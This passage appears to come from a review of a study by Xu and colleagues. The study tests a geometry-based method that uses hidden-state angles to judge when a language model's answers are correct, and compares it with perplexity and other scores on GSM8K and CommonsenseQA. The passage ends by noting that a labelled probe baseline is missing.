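The geometry method did best on every dataset, though by only a point on CommonsenseQA. Its lead also depended on the model. On GSM8K's maths problems, it beat perplexity by 18 points with Gemma 3 but by one point with Llama 3.2 (0.78 against 0.77). With the abstention rule, an average of 75% of the answers it allowed were correct, the highest in the comparison. The methods became closer in accuracy as the share of questions answered rose, because with fewer refusals every method approaches the model's ordinary accuracy.

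Shuffling any one of the four measurements between examples reduced performance by a similar amount, so no single measurement accounts for the result. Xu and colleagues also trained calibrators on most of the competing scores to check whether the gain came merely from training a calibrator. The calibrated scores often did worse than the raw ones.

The geometry method uses labels for right and wrong answers to choose its average directions, fit its two Gaussians and train its calibrator, while most of the competing scores were designed to work without labels. The comparison leaves out the most obvious baseline, a probe trained on the hidden states with the same labels, so it is unclear how much the angles add to what such a probe would detect.
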